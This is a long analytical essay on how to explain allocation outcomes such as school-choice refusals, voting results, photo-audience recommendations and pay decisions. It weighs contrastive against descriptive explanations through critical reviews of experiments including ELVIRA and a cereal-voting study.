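A single cutoff for A cannot explain why student 2 was not admitted, since she outscored the student who got in. *The Cutoff Structure of Top Trading Cycles in School Choice* (Leshno and Lo, 2018) proves that cutoffs can still describe the result if there is one for every pair of schools. Each cutoff is the lowest priority at one school that anybody traded for a place at another. A student gets her favourite among the schools for which at least one of her priorities meets the cutoff. Student 1 traded 85 points at B for a place at A, while student 2 had only 60 points at B. Nobody got into A by using priority at A itself. The district's correct but strange answer to student 2 is therefore that she did not get into A because her score at B was too low.

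She could also misread the answer, because in so small an example the cutoffs describe only the trades that took place. She might conclude that no score at A would have helped her, but with a score above 90 there, she would have received A's offer and kept it.

Leshno and Lo point out that students cannot combine priorities from several schools, which may also puzzle people. In their example, 300 students compete for 240 places at two schools, and two-thirds of them prefer the first. A student at the top of one school's order and the bottom of the other's gets her first choice, while a student in the middle of both does not get into the first school.

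In a district with 100 schools, explaining one refusal takes one comparison under deferred acceptance but up to 100 under top trading cycles, one for each school where the student might have had something to trade. Gonczarowski and Thomas (2022), in *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, proved that no substantially shorter description will work in general when there are many more students than schools. They also quote Boston's reasons for choosing deferred acceptance in 2005, which included a complaint about the "behind the scenes mechanized trading" in top trading cycles. The complaint seems fair, because a district can give a true contrastive answer under either rule but can give a short one about the school the student asked about only under deferred acceptance.

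### When a lottery decides

Schools often have many applicants with equal priority, and a random number then decides between them. The district can still explain a refusal by comparing the student with the last one admitted. For example, both lived within a mile of the school, but he had a better lottery number. Unlike a placebo explanation, this gives the real reason for the decision, but it doesn't give her a reason to think that he should have the place. A descriptive answer, that everyone with her priority had the same chance, may do more to persuade her that the result is legitimate.

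### Justifying a match from principles

The answers so far depend on the rule the district used. Another approach starts from principles that people already accept, which economists call axioms, and shows that they force the outcome. Boixel and Endriss (2020) developed it for voting in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*. One of their examples asks why a should win when two voters rank the options a, b, c and a third ranks them c, b, a.

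- If the first voter were the only one, a should win, because it is her favourite.
- The second and third voters have exactly opposite rankings, so between them all three options should tie.
- When two groups' winners overlap, the options in the overlap should win among everyone together. The only overlap is a.

The program finds such arguments by adding the claim that a does not win and looking for a minimal contradiction, much as Khan's program does with satellite schedules. The axioms must also be consistent, since inconsistent axioms would justify anything. Finding every minimal justification took 5 to 30 minutes with just three voters and three options. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (2022) later offered a more efficient method.

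Loustalot Knapp (2022), in *Justification of Matching Outcomes*, extended the approach to matchings that pair each member of one group with one member of another. A student usually cares only about her own place, so the program can justify just that part of the matching, including why she did not get her first choice. In the original three-student example, stability alone explains why student 3 cannot have B. If she had it, student 1 would be at A or C. If student 1 were at C, she would have a valid complaint about B, where she has 85 points to student 3's 75. If student 1 were at A, student 2 would have a valid complaint, because student 2 wants A and has higher priority there.

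This takes longer than quoting the cutoff but, unlike the cutoff, it shows student 3 that no stable matching could have given her B. Whether it persuades her depends on whether she cares about stability. Boixel and Endriss prove that one set of axioms cannot justify two different outcomes from the same votes, but different sets can, so an organiser could choose axioms to suit the outcome. They suggest that a committee might publish the most convincing of several justifications, even if that justification relies on axioms other than those that characterise the committee's voting rule. In Miller's terms, that is a justification of the result, and voters may learn little from it about how the committee reached that result.

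Nobody seems to have tested either program's output on the people it is meant for. Suryanarayana and colleagues' survey lists no user study for either in its table of evaluations. Endriss wrote in the lecture slides *Explainability in Social Choice* (2024) that researchers do not yet know what makes such an explanation good or convincing, and that finding out will require careful empirical studies.

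### Do people understand these answers, and can they check them?

Economists have run several experiments on how well people understand matching rules. Those described here vary the rule, its description, or the feedback participants receive, but none compares contrastive with descriptive wording. They provide evidence about whether a student could follow a "why not" answer, and only indirect evidence about whether she would accept it.

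Most people can learn how deferred acceptance works, but they may not learn that ranking their options truthfully is their best strategy. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested 542 people, each of whom competed with three computerised players for four prizes. After training in the standard description of the rule, 76% worked out a result correctly at the first attempt. But on a test of whether they understood that misstating their ranking could not help them, they scored 56% on average, against 54% for people who had learned almost nothing about the rule. One question asked whether somebody who ranked B first and got C might have got A by ranking A first. A refused student could easily ask the same question about her own list, and if she gets the answer wrong, she will blame the way she ranked her choices.

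A different description worked better, and the group that read it scored 71%. It told participants that the other players' rankings and the priorities determine which prizes they could get, and that they receive whichever of those they ranked highest. This closely resembles a cutoff answer, which also separates the schools open to a student from her choice among them. Cutoff answers could plausibly teach the same lesson, though the experiment did not test this. Better understanding did not change behaviour much on average, and honest ranking ranged from 48% to 59% across the groups.

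Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, ran the first laboratory school-choice experiment with parents. Parents misreported their preferences about as often as students did, and deferred acceptance did not produce significantly more honest reports than two rules that people can manipulate.

Misreporting changes the true answer to a "why not" question. Suppose student 2 in the original example cautiously ranks C first. She gets C, student 1 gets A, and A's cutoff falls to 70. If student 2 asks why she isn't at A, the answer is that her 90 points were enough, but she ranked C higher. The matching is stable under the lists students submitted, but not under their true preferences. In Hermstrüwer's experiment, when participants learned only the rules of deferred acceptance, just a third of the matchings were stable under their true preferences. When participants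 received only the advice that strategic ranking would not help them, all of the matchings were. A district that wants to give good answers should therefore probably give students this advice before they submit their lists.

Students may also doubt that the district computed the match correctly. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* shows that published cutoffs let students check this, and reports strong support from a laboratory experiment. According to Hakimov's description of an earlier version, the experiment measured whether participants could use the feedback to verify their matches under deferred acceptance. A student who suspects an error has an obvious reason not to accept a refusal, although a student who can verify the refusal may still not accept it.

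Students cannot detect a dishonest district from cutoffs alone. If officials kept B's place for a friend and announced a cutoff of 95, student 1 would see that her 85 fell short but could not tell that no admitted student had 95. The paper's remedy is to combine cutoffs with a procedure in which students name one school at a time and see how schools respond. Gonczarowski and Thomas give a more general reason why cutoffs are not enough. For students to detect every possible error, the information the district provides has to grow with the number of students, under both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles.

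The scores may also be wrong. In the trading example with the changed scores, under deferred acceptance, suppose that student 2's 80 points at A include 15 for a sibling who does not exist. With her true score of 65, she would have lost A to student 1 in the first round, student 3 would have kept B, and students 1 and 3 would both have had their first choice. The false claim does not help student 2, who ends up at C either way, but it moves student 1 to B and student 3 to A. Student 1 is then told that A's cutoff was 90 and she had 70, which matches the records.

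A district would miss student 2's claim if it checked only the claims students had used to get their final places. In simulations, Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (*Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, 2026) find that such checks can overlook false claims that change the allocation. Their procedure checks claims while the program runs, and it checks only those that could put a student above a school's cutoff at that point. It would catch student 2's claim in the first round, when she and student 1 both apply to A.

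## Do contrastive explanations beat descriptive ones when the outcome is not what the person wanted?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment about group photos. On most social networks, whoever uploads a photo decides who can see it. The other people in it can untag themselves or ask the uploader to delete it, but the wrong people may already have seen it. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) presented a program that recommends an audience after considering what everyone in the photo wants. Mosca and Such's longer 2022 account included an experiment that compared a descriptive and a contrastive explanation of the same recommendations and found no overall difference. The contrastive explanation may do better among people who don't get the audience they wanted, but the evidence for this is weak.

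Choosing a photo's audience is similar enough to an allocation to be a useful comparison, since one person's wish fails because of what other people want. But everyone in the photo gets the same audience, and nobody takes a place from anybody else.

### How ELVIRA chooses and explains an audience

In the 2022 paper's example, Alice, Bob and Charlie appear in a photo together. Alice wants five of their friends to see it, while Bob and Charlie would each show it to two of those five. ELVIRA recommends showing it to the three friends whom Bob or Charlie would include, so two of Alice's five can't see it.

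To reach this result, the program considers each person's preferred audience and a compromise. It gives every option two scores for each person. The first measures utility, which depends mainly on how close the person is to those who would see the photo or miss it. The second measures how well the option fits the person's values, such as making others happy or getting one's own way, ranked beforehand from a questionnaire. The program multiplies the two scores and adds up the results for everyone. Alice's choice totals −35 and the compromise totals 31.5.

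The program then tests each possible audience against three objections: another audience might have a higher total, another with at least as high a total might fit people's values better, or somebody might refuse. It recommends the audience that survives all three. The descriptive explanation, which Mosca and Such call "general", presents the case for the recommended audience. The contrastive explanation also uses the objections that ruled out the person's own choice.

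The experiment compared these two with a baseline. All three texts began by describing the conflict and listing what each person had asked for. They continued differently:

| Text | What Alice reads next | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | the recommendation "is the best compromise that solves the conflict" | 12 words |
| General | the same, plus reasons such as "everyone's privacy would be preserved" | 60 words |
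| Contrastive | most of the general text, plus faults in her own choice, such as "you would not make others happy" | 120 words |

Even the baseline shows Alice what Bob and Charlie wanted, and that the result is a compromise between their wishes and hers. That may be enough explanation for some people.

### What the experiment found

Mosca and Such recruited 68 people online and kept the answers of 64. Each participant looked at three photos with short descriptions and imagined being one of the people in each. They chose whether to keep the photo private, show it to common friends, show it to friends of friends, or make it public. They also said whether they would mind a larger or smaller audience. The software invented preferences for two other people in the photo, at least one of whom always disagreed with the participant. ELVIRA then recommended a solution.

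Participants then saw all three texts in random order and, for each one, rated their agreement with eight statements about the quality of the explanation, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). This gave ratings for 192 conflicts. ELVIRA recommended what the participant wanted in 71 of them and something else in the other 121.

The general and contrastive explanations both did significantly better than the baseline on all eight statements, but did not differ significantly from each other on any of them.

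When Mosca and Such looked separately at the conflicts that participants had won and lost, both explanations still beat the baseline in each group. They report that participants tended to prefer the general text after winning and the contrastive text after losing, but this difference reached or approached statistical significance on only one statement, "The explanation provided complete information about how the tool works." On that statement, the general text scored higher among winners (p = .034) and the contrastive text scored higher among losers (p = .057), so only the result for winners is significant at the usual .05 level.

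The clearer of the two results favours descriptive explanations among people who got what they wanted. Both results concern satisfaction with the explanation, and participants did not say whether they would accept the recommendation.

After a pilot, the researchers also added a question about which of the three texts participants preferred. That is a more natural test of which explanation people like, but the researchers do not discuss the answers in the written results.

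### Could the pattern be chance?

Comparing two texts on eight statements in two groups takes 16 comparisons. If people had no preference between the texts and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one p-value below .05. The real chance is lower, because someone who finds a text complete will probably also find it detailed. The researchers corrected for comparing three texts with each other, but they do not report a correction for testing eight statements.

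On the other hand, the two results are on the same statement and point in opposite directions, as we would expect if contrast helps only people who have something to ask about. The right test would use both results to check whether the gap between the texts changes with the outcome. Working back from the two p-values suggests that this test would give a p-value of about .005 if all the ratings were independent, or about .04 after multiplying by eight to allow for the choice of statement. So the reversal may well be real, but it could arise because winners dislike contrastive texts, even if losers are indifferent. The claim about losers depends on the result with p = .057.

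The ratings were not independent either. The published test statistics match an analysis that treats the ratings as 576 independent sets (three texts for each of 192 conflicts), but only 64 people gave them. Someone who likes contrastive texts will tend to like them for all three photos, so 192 conflicts provide less information than 192 people would, and the reported p-values may be too low. But each participant also rated both the contrastive and the descriptive text for the same conflict. Comparing these ratings directly would remove the differences between generous and strict raters, which might reveal a preference that the published analysis missed. A reanalysis could therefore raise or lower the p-value of .057.

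The overall result also does not show that the two explanations are equally good, because a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

### Could it be something other than the contrast?

In Alice's example, the contrastive text is about twice as long as the general one and repeats most of it. The texts' ratings differed only on the statement about completeness, where a longer text has the most obvious advantage. Participants also saw the texts together, so they could tell that one contained information the others left out. Losers might have rated any 120-word text as more complete than a 60-word one, even if the extra words had described further merits of the recommendation.

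Length doesn't easily explain the winners' response, though, since they rated the general text as more complete. A likelier reason is that they had no foil. The contrastive text compares the recommendation with the person's own choice, and for the winners these were the same, so there was no unwanted outcome to explain. The finding about winners is therefore plausible, but it is nearly true by definition and doesn't help decide what to tell the losers.

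The general text may also have had a defect that affected only losers. Alice's version includes the phrase "you would get your way", although two of the friends she chose cannot see the photo. ELVIRA includes the phrase because Alice said she would be happy with a smaller audience, and its formula rates the compromise as at least as good for her as her own choice. But most people would take the phrase to mean that they got what they asked for. A loser who read it might reasonably have rated the general text lower, and her rating would then show only that people dislike explanations that seem false. The contrastive text in the example omits the phrase and makes the same point better, with a reminder that Alice didn't mind sharing with fewer people.

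A fairer comparison would use two texts of the same length, both true as ordinarily understood, that differ only in whether they mention the foil.

### How the finding became firmer

Mosca and Such state their conclusions fairly cautiously, calling them "intuitions" and writing that participants "seem to favour contrastive explanations" when the recommendation differs from their preference. They then designed the final version of ELVIRA to give a contrastive explanation to users who don't get the outcome they wanted and a general one to those who do. This is sensible even on weak evidence, because the worst likely result is that some people read a few more words than they need.

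In their survey, Suryanarayana and colleagues write that for people who did not get the outcome they wanted, contrastive explanations "were found to be more appealing than general descriptive explanations". The result was only a tendency (p = .057), and it concerned a single rating of completeness, not general appeal. The survey omits the p-value, the lack of any overall difference, and the significant result, which was that winners rated the general text as more complete.

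The sentence comes directly after a similar claim about the survey authors' own voting experiment, so a reader could easily take the two as independent confirmations of one effect. Anyone relying on the survey would probably conclude that researchers had settled the question for people with unmet preferences, but the ELVIRA experiment at most makes the claim a good hypothesis.

### Why the studies of acceptance do not settle it

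Mosca and Such asked about acceptance in their 2021 paper. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of four systems: ELVIRA, one that considered only utility, one that considered only values, and one that imitated Facebook by picking one person in the photo as the uploader and using that person's preference. After each of six photos, participants rated how likely they would be to accept the recommendation and how likely they thought the others would be to. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with what the system had told them.

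People were more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those of the utility-only system or the imitation of Facebook, but the differences were small, and Mosca and Such count some results with p-values up to .1. ELVIRA also got the best ratings for its explanations and was the only system with a positive average on all eight statements.

The systems often recommended different audiences and also described their recommendations differently, so this result does not show that contrastive explanations raise acceptance. ELVIRA gave reasons, while the other systems' texts mainly reported the conflict and its solution. Participants might have accepted ELVIRA's recommendations because they were better compromises, because they were better explained, or both. Even if the explanations did raise acceptance, the study could not separate the effects of contrastive and descriptive ones, because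 ELVIRA gave losers only contrastive explanations and winners only descriptive ones.

Participants found ELVIRA's explanations significantly more satisfactory than those of the values-only system, but they were not significantly more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations. The two systems also made different recommendations, so this doesn't prove that better explanations leave acceptance unchanged. It is still a good reason not to treat ratings of explanations as a measure of acceptance.

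The 2022 paper repeated the design with 335 people and got much the same results. In both studies the researchers also looked for subgroups that accepted ELVIRA's recommendations more readily than those of the values-only system. In 2021 they found this advantage among older people and those with less education, for example. In 2022 they also found it in cases where the recommendation matched what the participant wanted. They reported no advantage in cases where it didn't match, although those were the cases in which participants received contrastive explanations. The researchers tested many subgroups, so this result deserves little weight, but it does not support the idea that contrastive explanations win over disappointed people.

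When explaining their answers, participants who had used ELVIRA wrote more often about respecting the others' wishes and finding a fair compromise. Hearing what the other people want may itself make a disappointing result easier to accept. The 64-person experiment could not have detected this, because even its baseline listed everyone's preferences.

### When the outcome is a surprise

Research on predictions provides some stronger evidence for contrastive explanations. In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) asked 83 people to imagine using an AI system at work. Some played the director of a childcare centre and learned whether the system predicted that a child would get a priority place or go on a waiting list. Others played a sales representative at a telecommunications company and learned which customers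 the system predicted would leave.

Participants first saw the details of a case, with some statistics, and guessed the outcome. Then they saw the prediction with two explanations side by side. The basic one listed the facts that had led to the prediction. The contrastive one began with the outcome someone might have expected, then explained why the prediction differed. For example, the director reads that children who already have good childcare are usually much more likely to go on the waiting list than to get priority. But if their parents also have challenging jobs and their health is average, they are almost certain to get priority.

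In the childcare cases, participants preferred the contrastive explanation 112 times and the basic one 45 times. In the telecommunications cases the count was 117 to 78. In the rest they liked both or neither. The advantage was greater when the prediction contradicted the participant's own guess, as these average ratings out of 5 show:

| Rating | Guess was right: contrastive | Guess was right: basic | Guess was wrong: contrastive | Guess was wrong: basic |
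|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare: helps me understand | 3.61 | 3.20 | 3.61 | 2.66 |
| Childcare: willing to act on it | 3.64 | 3.41 | 3.40 | 2.87 |
| Telecoms: helps me understand | 3.45 | 3.35 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| Telecoms: willing to act on it | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.25 | 2.83 |

(The wrong guesses include cases in which the participant couldn't decide. All the differences between the two explanations are significant for childcare. For telecommunications, only the difference in willingness to act after a wrong guess is.)

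In the childcare cases, the contrastive explanation helped participants' understanding equally whether they had guessed correctly or not. The gap between the two explanations was wider after a wrong guess because the basic, descriptive explanation helped less. This may reflect a weakness of descriptive explanations for people who are surprised, rather than an extra benefit of contrastive ones.

Length is again a problem, since the contrastive explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29. But Maruf and colleagues have some evidence that length does not fully explain the preference. In the telecommunications cases, when the outcome was unsurprising but a seemingly important fact had made no difference, participants preferred the contrastive explanation 14 times and the basic one 20 times. When the contrastive explanation dealt only with why the outcome was surprising, they preferred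 it 69 times and the basic one 27 times. People seem to value the extra words only when they address a surprising outcome.

A person can be disappointed by an outcome without being surprised by it. In the shift example, Ana may want the morning and fully expect not to get it, perhaps because she never does. The director in this study was also judging other people's children and had nothing to lose. Willingness to act on a prediction is closer to acceptance than a completeness rating is, but the study measured it in a manager who uses the system, and the family on the waiting list might feel differently. The study supports contrastive explanations for people like Ana to the extent that the result puzzles them, but it offers little guidance for those who understand the result and resent it.

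In a second experiment, the same team examined more directly what people want to know. They asked 89 people to imagine being patients for whom a system had predicted a high or low risk of heart disease. Participants received a basic explanation and a goal, then chose at least three of six follow-up questions. Those whose goal was to change a high-risk prediction most often prioritized asking which changes would lead to a different one. "Why wasn't I given a specific different prediction?" ranked fourth in that group, third among those trying to understand a high-risk prediction, and last among those trying to keep a low-risk one.

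This fits the idea that people with good news have little use for "why not" answers. It also suggests that people with bad news would rather hear how to get a different result. Unlike a patient who can stop smoking, Ana can't change how much Ben dislikes evenings. In an allocation, a contrastive explanation may therefore often be people's second choice, given because they have no way to get a different result.

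### When the contrastive explanation is the shorter one

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) report a larger survey in which length had the opposite effect. They gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, good or bad news from a medical diagnosis, or a good or bad film recommendation. Each participant ranked six explanations. A "complete" explanation listed all the relevant factors. Three shorter ones used a contrast: with another person who had the opposite outcome, with the participant's own past, or with a hypothetical change in the participant's circumstances (a counterfactual explanation). The remaining two described similar people who had the same outcome.

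Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understanding, usefulness and trust, and they also liked it best. This shows that people don't always want short, contrastive answers. Together with the ELVIRA experiment, it suggests that people asked to judge explanations tend to prefer the one with the most information.

When the loan was refused, the complete explanation was less popular, and participants most liked the counterfactual explanation and the contrast with another applicant. Both were shorter than the complete explanation, so their popularity can't be due to length. This is probably the best evidence so far that people who have been turned down can find a contrast attractive in itself.

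This evidence does not yet show that contrast helps whenever people don't get what they want. Contrasts did about as well as the complete explanation for the bad diagnosis and the late arrival, but not for the bad film recommendation. The three scenarios that favoured contrasts had high stakes as well as bad news, and either could be the reason. A counterfactual explanation is also more useful to a loan applicant than it usually is in an allocation. And like the participants in the 64-person study, these people judged explanations of an imaginary decision and did not say whether they would accept the decision.

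Of the 77 people who commented on comparisons, 13 wanted none and another 14 did not want to be compared with other people. One objection was that "everyone has different personal context". A bank can explain a refusal using only the applicant's own finances, but a manager explaining the shifts to Ana can hardly avoid mentioning Ben, or at least an unnamed colleague.

### What a good descriptive explanation can do

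The general text in the ELVIRA experiment was rather vague. Participants read that the recommendation satisfied everyone's preferences as much as possible, with little indication of how. A contrastive explanation could be more effective than this text but less effective than a better descriptive one.

Nizri, Azaria and Hazon studied a more substantial descriptive explanation in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing money that people have earned together. Each person gets the average amount they add to the group's earnings across every order in which the members could have joined. Suppose Fay can earn $40 alone, Gus can earn nothing alone, and together they earn $100. Gus adds $60 if he joins second and nothing if he joins first, so he gets the average, $30, and Fay gets the remaining $70.

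Gus may well think this unfair, since without him Fay would have had only $40. The averages are correct but not very persuasive. Nizri and colleagues' program instead splits the problem into simpler ones whose answers seem obviously fair. Fay can earn $40 alone, so that part should go to her. Neither can earn the extra $60 without the other, so they should share it equally. Adding the parts again gives Fay $70 and Gus $30. This works because the Shapley value is additive, meaning that dividing each part separately and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing the whole.

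In an experiment with 630 people, Nizri and colleagues found that participants considered Shapley divisions fairer with these explanations than with no explanation or with explanations generated by other methods. The experiment measured perceived fairness, which is closer to acceptance than a rating of the explanation is. It also involved a real kind of allocation, in which more money for one person means less for another.

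The explanation is descriptive, since it never mentions an alternative division. Yet it would answer much of Gus's question if he asked why he didn't get half. It points to a difference between him and Fay, her ability to earn $40 alone, which is what Lipton requires of a contrastive explanation. The two kinds are therefore less distinct in practice than in their definitions. A descriptive explanation that includes the decisive difference may satisfy a disappointed person as much as an explanation that names the alternative.

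The experiment did not include a contrastive explanation. Gus could have been told that with an equal split, Fay would gain only $10 from a partnership that brings in an extra $60, while he would gain $50. That might have persuaded him more, or it might have made him dwell on the $50. Nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of explanation against each other on a division like this, and no newer study seems to have repeated the ELVIRA comparison with an allocation in which people compete for the same places, tasks or money.

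## Do explanations help most when the outcome is worst for the person?

Explanations seem to help more when the outcome is worse for the person. For decisions that combine many people's preferences, the main evidence is the voting experiment by Suryanarayana and colleagues, which is consistent with decades of research on how employees react to pay freezes, layoffs and rejections. But the experiment does not show that the contrast causes the benefit, although the same researchers later described it in their survey as a test of contrastive explanations.

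### An election nobody wins

Suryanarayana and colleagues recruited 465 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played one of 29 voters choosing the best of three unfamiliar cereal brands. The researchers assigned everyone a ranking of the brands, so that nobody's own tastes mattered, and tied a bonus to it. The bonus was twice as large if a participant's second choice won as it was if their third choice won. A win for their first choice would have doubled it again, but the researchers made sure this never happened, because people who had just received the top bonus might have felt obliged to say they were satisfied.

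Participants studied a table of all the votes and then learned who had won, but not which voting rule had produced the result. After that, the groups differed:

- 158 people received no explanation.
- 153 people received three reasons written by other people. For each election, 15 workers with no stake in the result had each suggested three reasons in the winner's favour, and another 20 had picked the most convincing.
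- 154 people received up to three reasons chosen by a program.

Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For satisfaction, they rated how satisfied they were with "the SELECTION MECHANISM ending up with" this winner, given the data. For acceptance, they rated whether the winner "was rightfully elected", and anyone who answered 1 or 2 could name another candidate who should have won. Last, they rated how they felt about missing the top bonus.

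The acceptance question is good because it asks directly whether the result is legitimate. The satisfaction question is harder to interpret because it asks about the mechanism and points people to the data, so it probably does not measure how satisfied they were with their own outcome.

### How the program chose its reasons

The researchers built six elections from four sets of votes, using two of the sets twice with different winners. This is one of the sets they used twice, with the candidates renamed A, B and C:

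| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | A | C |
| 6 | B | C | A |
| 7 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | B | A |

(Listing the rankings in this order reproduces the reasons that the researchers report for each election.)

Either B or C could reasonably win, depending on the voting rule. The program compares the candidates on six features, each of which comes from a rule or principle in voting theory:

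| Feature | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-place votes | 5 | 13 | 11 | B |
| Borda count (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second) | 24 | 31 | 32 | C |
| Head-to-head contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| First- and second-place votes together | 19 | 18 | 21 | C |
| Last-place votes (fewer is better) | 10 | 11 | 8 | C |
| Most votes against the candidate in any head-to-head contest (fewer is better) | 17 | 15 | 14 | C |

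The program then works as follows:

1. It drops every feature on which another candidate beats the winner.
2. For each remaining feature, it adds up the winner's lead over each of the other candidates.
3. It divides this sum by the highest value a candidate could get on the feature, so that it can compare features measured on different scales.
4. It shows the three features with the highest results, breaking ties at random.

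When B was the winner, only first-place votes passed the first step, so participants read a single reason. When C was the winner, five features passed. C won one more head-to-head contest than B and two more than A, and dividing the total of 3 by the maximum of 2 contests gives a score of 1.5. C had 3 fewer last-place votes than B and 2 fewer than A, and dividing the total of 5 by 29 gives about 0.17. First- and second-place votes together also score about 0.17. Participants read about these three features because the other two scored lower.

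The head-to-head result scores far above everything else because the formula counts contests and ignores their margins, even though C beat B by only 15 votes to 14. With three candidates, everyone who doesn't rank C last must rank it first or second, so two of the three reasons are equivalent. Suryanarayana and colleagues point out this kind of redundancy in the crowdsourced reasons, but their program also produced it in three of the six elections.

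### What the explanations changed

Both kinds of explanation significantly raised average satisfaction and acceptance. The increases were between 13% and 22% of the difference between the score without an explanation and the maximum of 5. If the average started at 3, it would rise by about 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is modest but worthwhile for a few lines of text.

The gains were larger among people whose third choice won than among those whose second choice won. The researchers call this difference significant but report no test of it. They describe testing the explanations separately within each group, which shows whether explanations helped that group but not whether they helped one group more. The ELVIRA analysis had much the same limitation. The averages differ in the expected direction, so the finding is plausible but less secure than the finding that explanations helped overall.

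The results also varied between elections. When first-place votes were the winner's only advantage, as in B's victory, explanations did not improve satisfaction and only slightly improved acceptance. Suryanarayana and colleagues suggest that people are already familiar with the idea that the candidate with the most first-place votes should win, so they don't need it explained. This can't fully explain the result, because explanations helped in two other elections where the winner had the most first-place votes and also led on the other five features.

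A simpler reading is that an explanation helps when it contains a good reason that people had not noticed. Anyone can see from the table that B has the most first-place votes, but few people will work out for themselves that C would beat each rival in a two-way contest. The largest improvements came in C's victory and a similar election, in which the winner led on everything except first-place votes. The comparison between B and C is especially useful because the votes were identical. However, only about 26 people saw each kind of explanation in each election, so the details could easily change in a larger study.

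The program's reasons had a clear advantage over the crowdsourced ones on one measure, the share of participants who thought another candidate should have won. They significantly reduced that share compared with both no explanation and the crowdsourced reasons. The crowdsourced reasons did not significantly reduce it compared with no explanation, perhaps because some of them were weak. When C won, one of the three most popular reasons cited first-place votes, but B had more of those, so a participant who checked the table would have found an argument for B.

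The program can't make that mistake, because its first step removes any feature on which the winner is behind. This also makes its explanations one-sided. When B won, participants read that B had the most first-place votes, but they read nothing about the five features that favoured C.

### Were these explanations contrastive?

In their survey, Suryanarayana and colleagues write that the experiment used "a contrastive explanation comparing the winning candidate to the participant's most preferred candidate". The method in the original paper does not support this description. The program takes as input the candidates, the winner, the features and the number of reasons to give, but not the participant's favourite, so supporters of A and B would have received the same reasons for C's victory. The workers who wrote the crowdsourced reasons had no particular voter's favourite in mind either. One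 of their reasons was that the two largest groups of voters had both put the winner first, which mentions no alternative.

The survey's description has some basis, because saying that C won every head-to-head contest implies that C beat the participant's favourite. But a contrastive explanation would have made that comparison directly, by telling a supporter of B that 15 of the 29 voters ranked C above B, and a supporter of A that 17 ranked C above A. The original paper does not describe any explanation of this kind.

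The researchers compared no explanation, reasons from people, and reasons from a program. Unlike Mosca and Such, they did not set out to compare a contrastive explanation with a descriptive one, so the experiment could not have shown that contrast was what helped, even if the explanations had been contrastive.

Suryanarayana and colleagues also warn in the survey that a voter's favourite can be the wrong foil. They describe an experiment by Tal and colleagues in which some participants abandoned their favourite and voted for whoever was leading in a poll. If that candidate then won, these voters probably wouldn't have wondered why their favourite had lost.

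### The people who didn't mind losing

As a sanity check, Suryanarayana and colleagues discarded the answers of everyone who said they were satisfied or highly satisfied at missing the top bonus. This probably removed some people who were clicking at random. But some people don't mind losing, and a good explanation might make others mind less, so the check may also have discarded sincere answers.

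That matters because participants answered the question after reading the explanation. If the explanations reconciled some people to losing the money, the researchers excluded some of the people the explanations helped most, and the true effect is larger than the reported one. If the explanations instead reminded people of what they had lost, the researchers would have excluded fewer people who take losing well from the explanation groups than from the group with no explanation. Those who remained would have raised the explanation groups' averages and made explanations look more effective than they were.

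The three groups ended up almost the same size, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers do not report how many people they removed from each. The exclusion rule may also have affected the comparison between second and third choices. Participants missed half of the top bonus if their second choice won and three-quarters if their third choice won, so more people in the second-choice group probably said they were satisfied and were removed. Those who remained would then be unusually unhappy for that group, which could make them either easier or harder to persuade.

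### Explaining bad news at work

Research on fairness at work involves real jobs and much larger losses. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 samples of employees, litigants, students and others, and found that fair procedures matter more to people when the outcome is bad. They count a clear and adequate explanation as part of a fair procedure, along with things like advance notice and a chance to be heard.

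In one experiment they describe, by Folger, Rosenfield and Robinson, an experimenter changed the rules of a task, and all 60 participants ended up with a bad outcome. Half believed they would have done better under the old rules, and half believed they would have done just as badly. Some in each half received a good explanation for the change. The explanation made more difference to the anger and resentment of those who believed the old rules would have helped them. Everyone's outcome was equally bad, so explanations seem to matter more when people can easily imagine a better alternative, which is the foil in a contrastive explanation. This pattern did not appear in how dissatisfied or upset participants felt, or in how fair they thought the outcome was. An explanation may therefore make people less resentful of a result without making them like it any better.

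Another study, by Schaubroeck, May and Brown, took place in a factory during a year-long pay freeze. Half of the employees attended workshops about how and why managers had decided on it. Employees who suffered more financially had less trust in the company and less commitment to it, but only among those who had not attended. However, employees at the workshops also learned that managers had considered their concerns and had applied the freeze impartially, so the reasons alone may not explain the difference.

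In other studies, people rated the quality of an explanation they had received. Gilliland and Beckstein surveyed 106 authors who had submitted articles to a psychology journal. Their opinion of the explanation was more closely tied to how fair they found the decision when the journal had rejected the article than when it had invited a revision. That could mean good explanations make rejections seem fairer, or that authors who resent a rejection also dislike the explanation.

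Brockner and Wiesenfeld also used a generous standard. Their table includes any study that found a significant interaction between procedure and outcome on at least one important measure. One study of employees disciplined by their supervisors qualified with 5 significant results out of 18. They do name five studies that found no such pattern and three that found the opposite on some measure. The studies measured such different things that Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect, so their review is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

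Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, statistically combined the results of 54 samples. They found that explanations strongly affected both judgements of fairness and how people responded, and that the effects were larger after unfavourable outcomes. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report on the study, employees who receive an adequate explanation of an unpleasant decision are about 43% less likely to retaliate, but an inadequate explanation may be worse than none.

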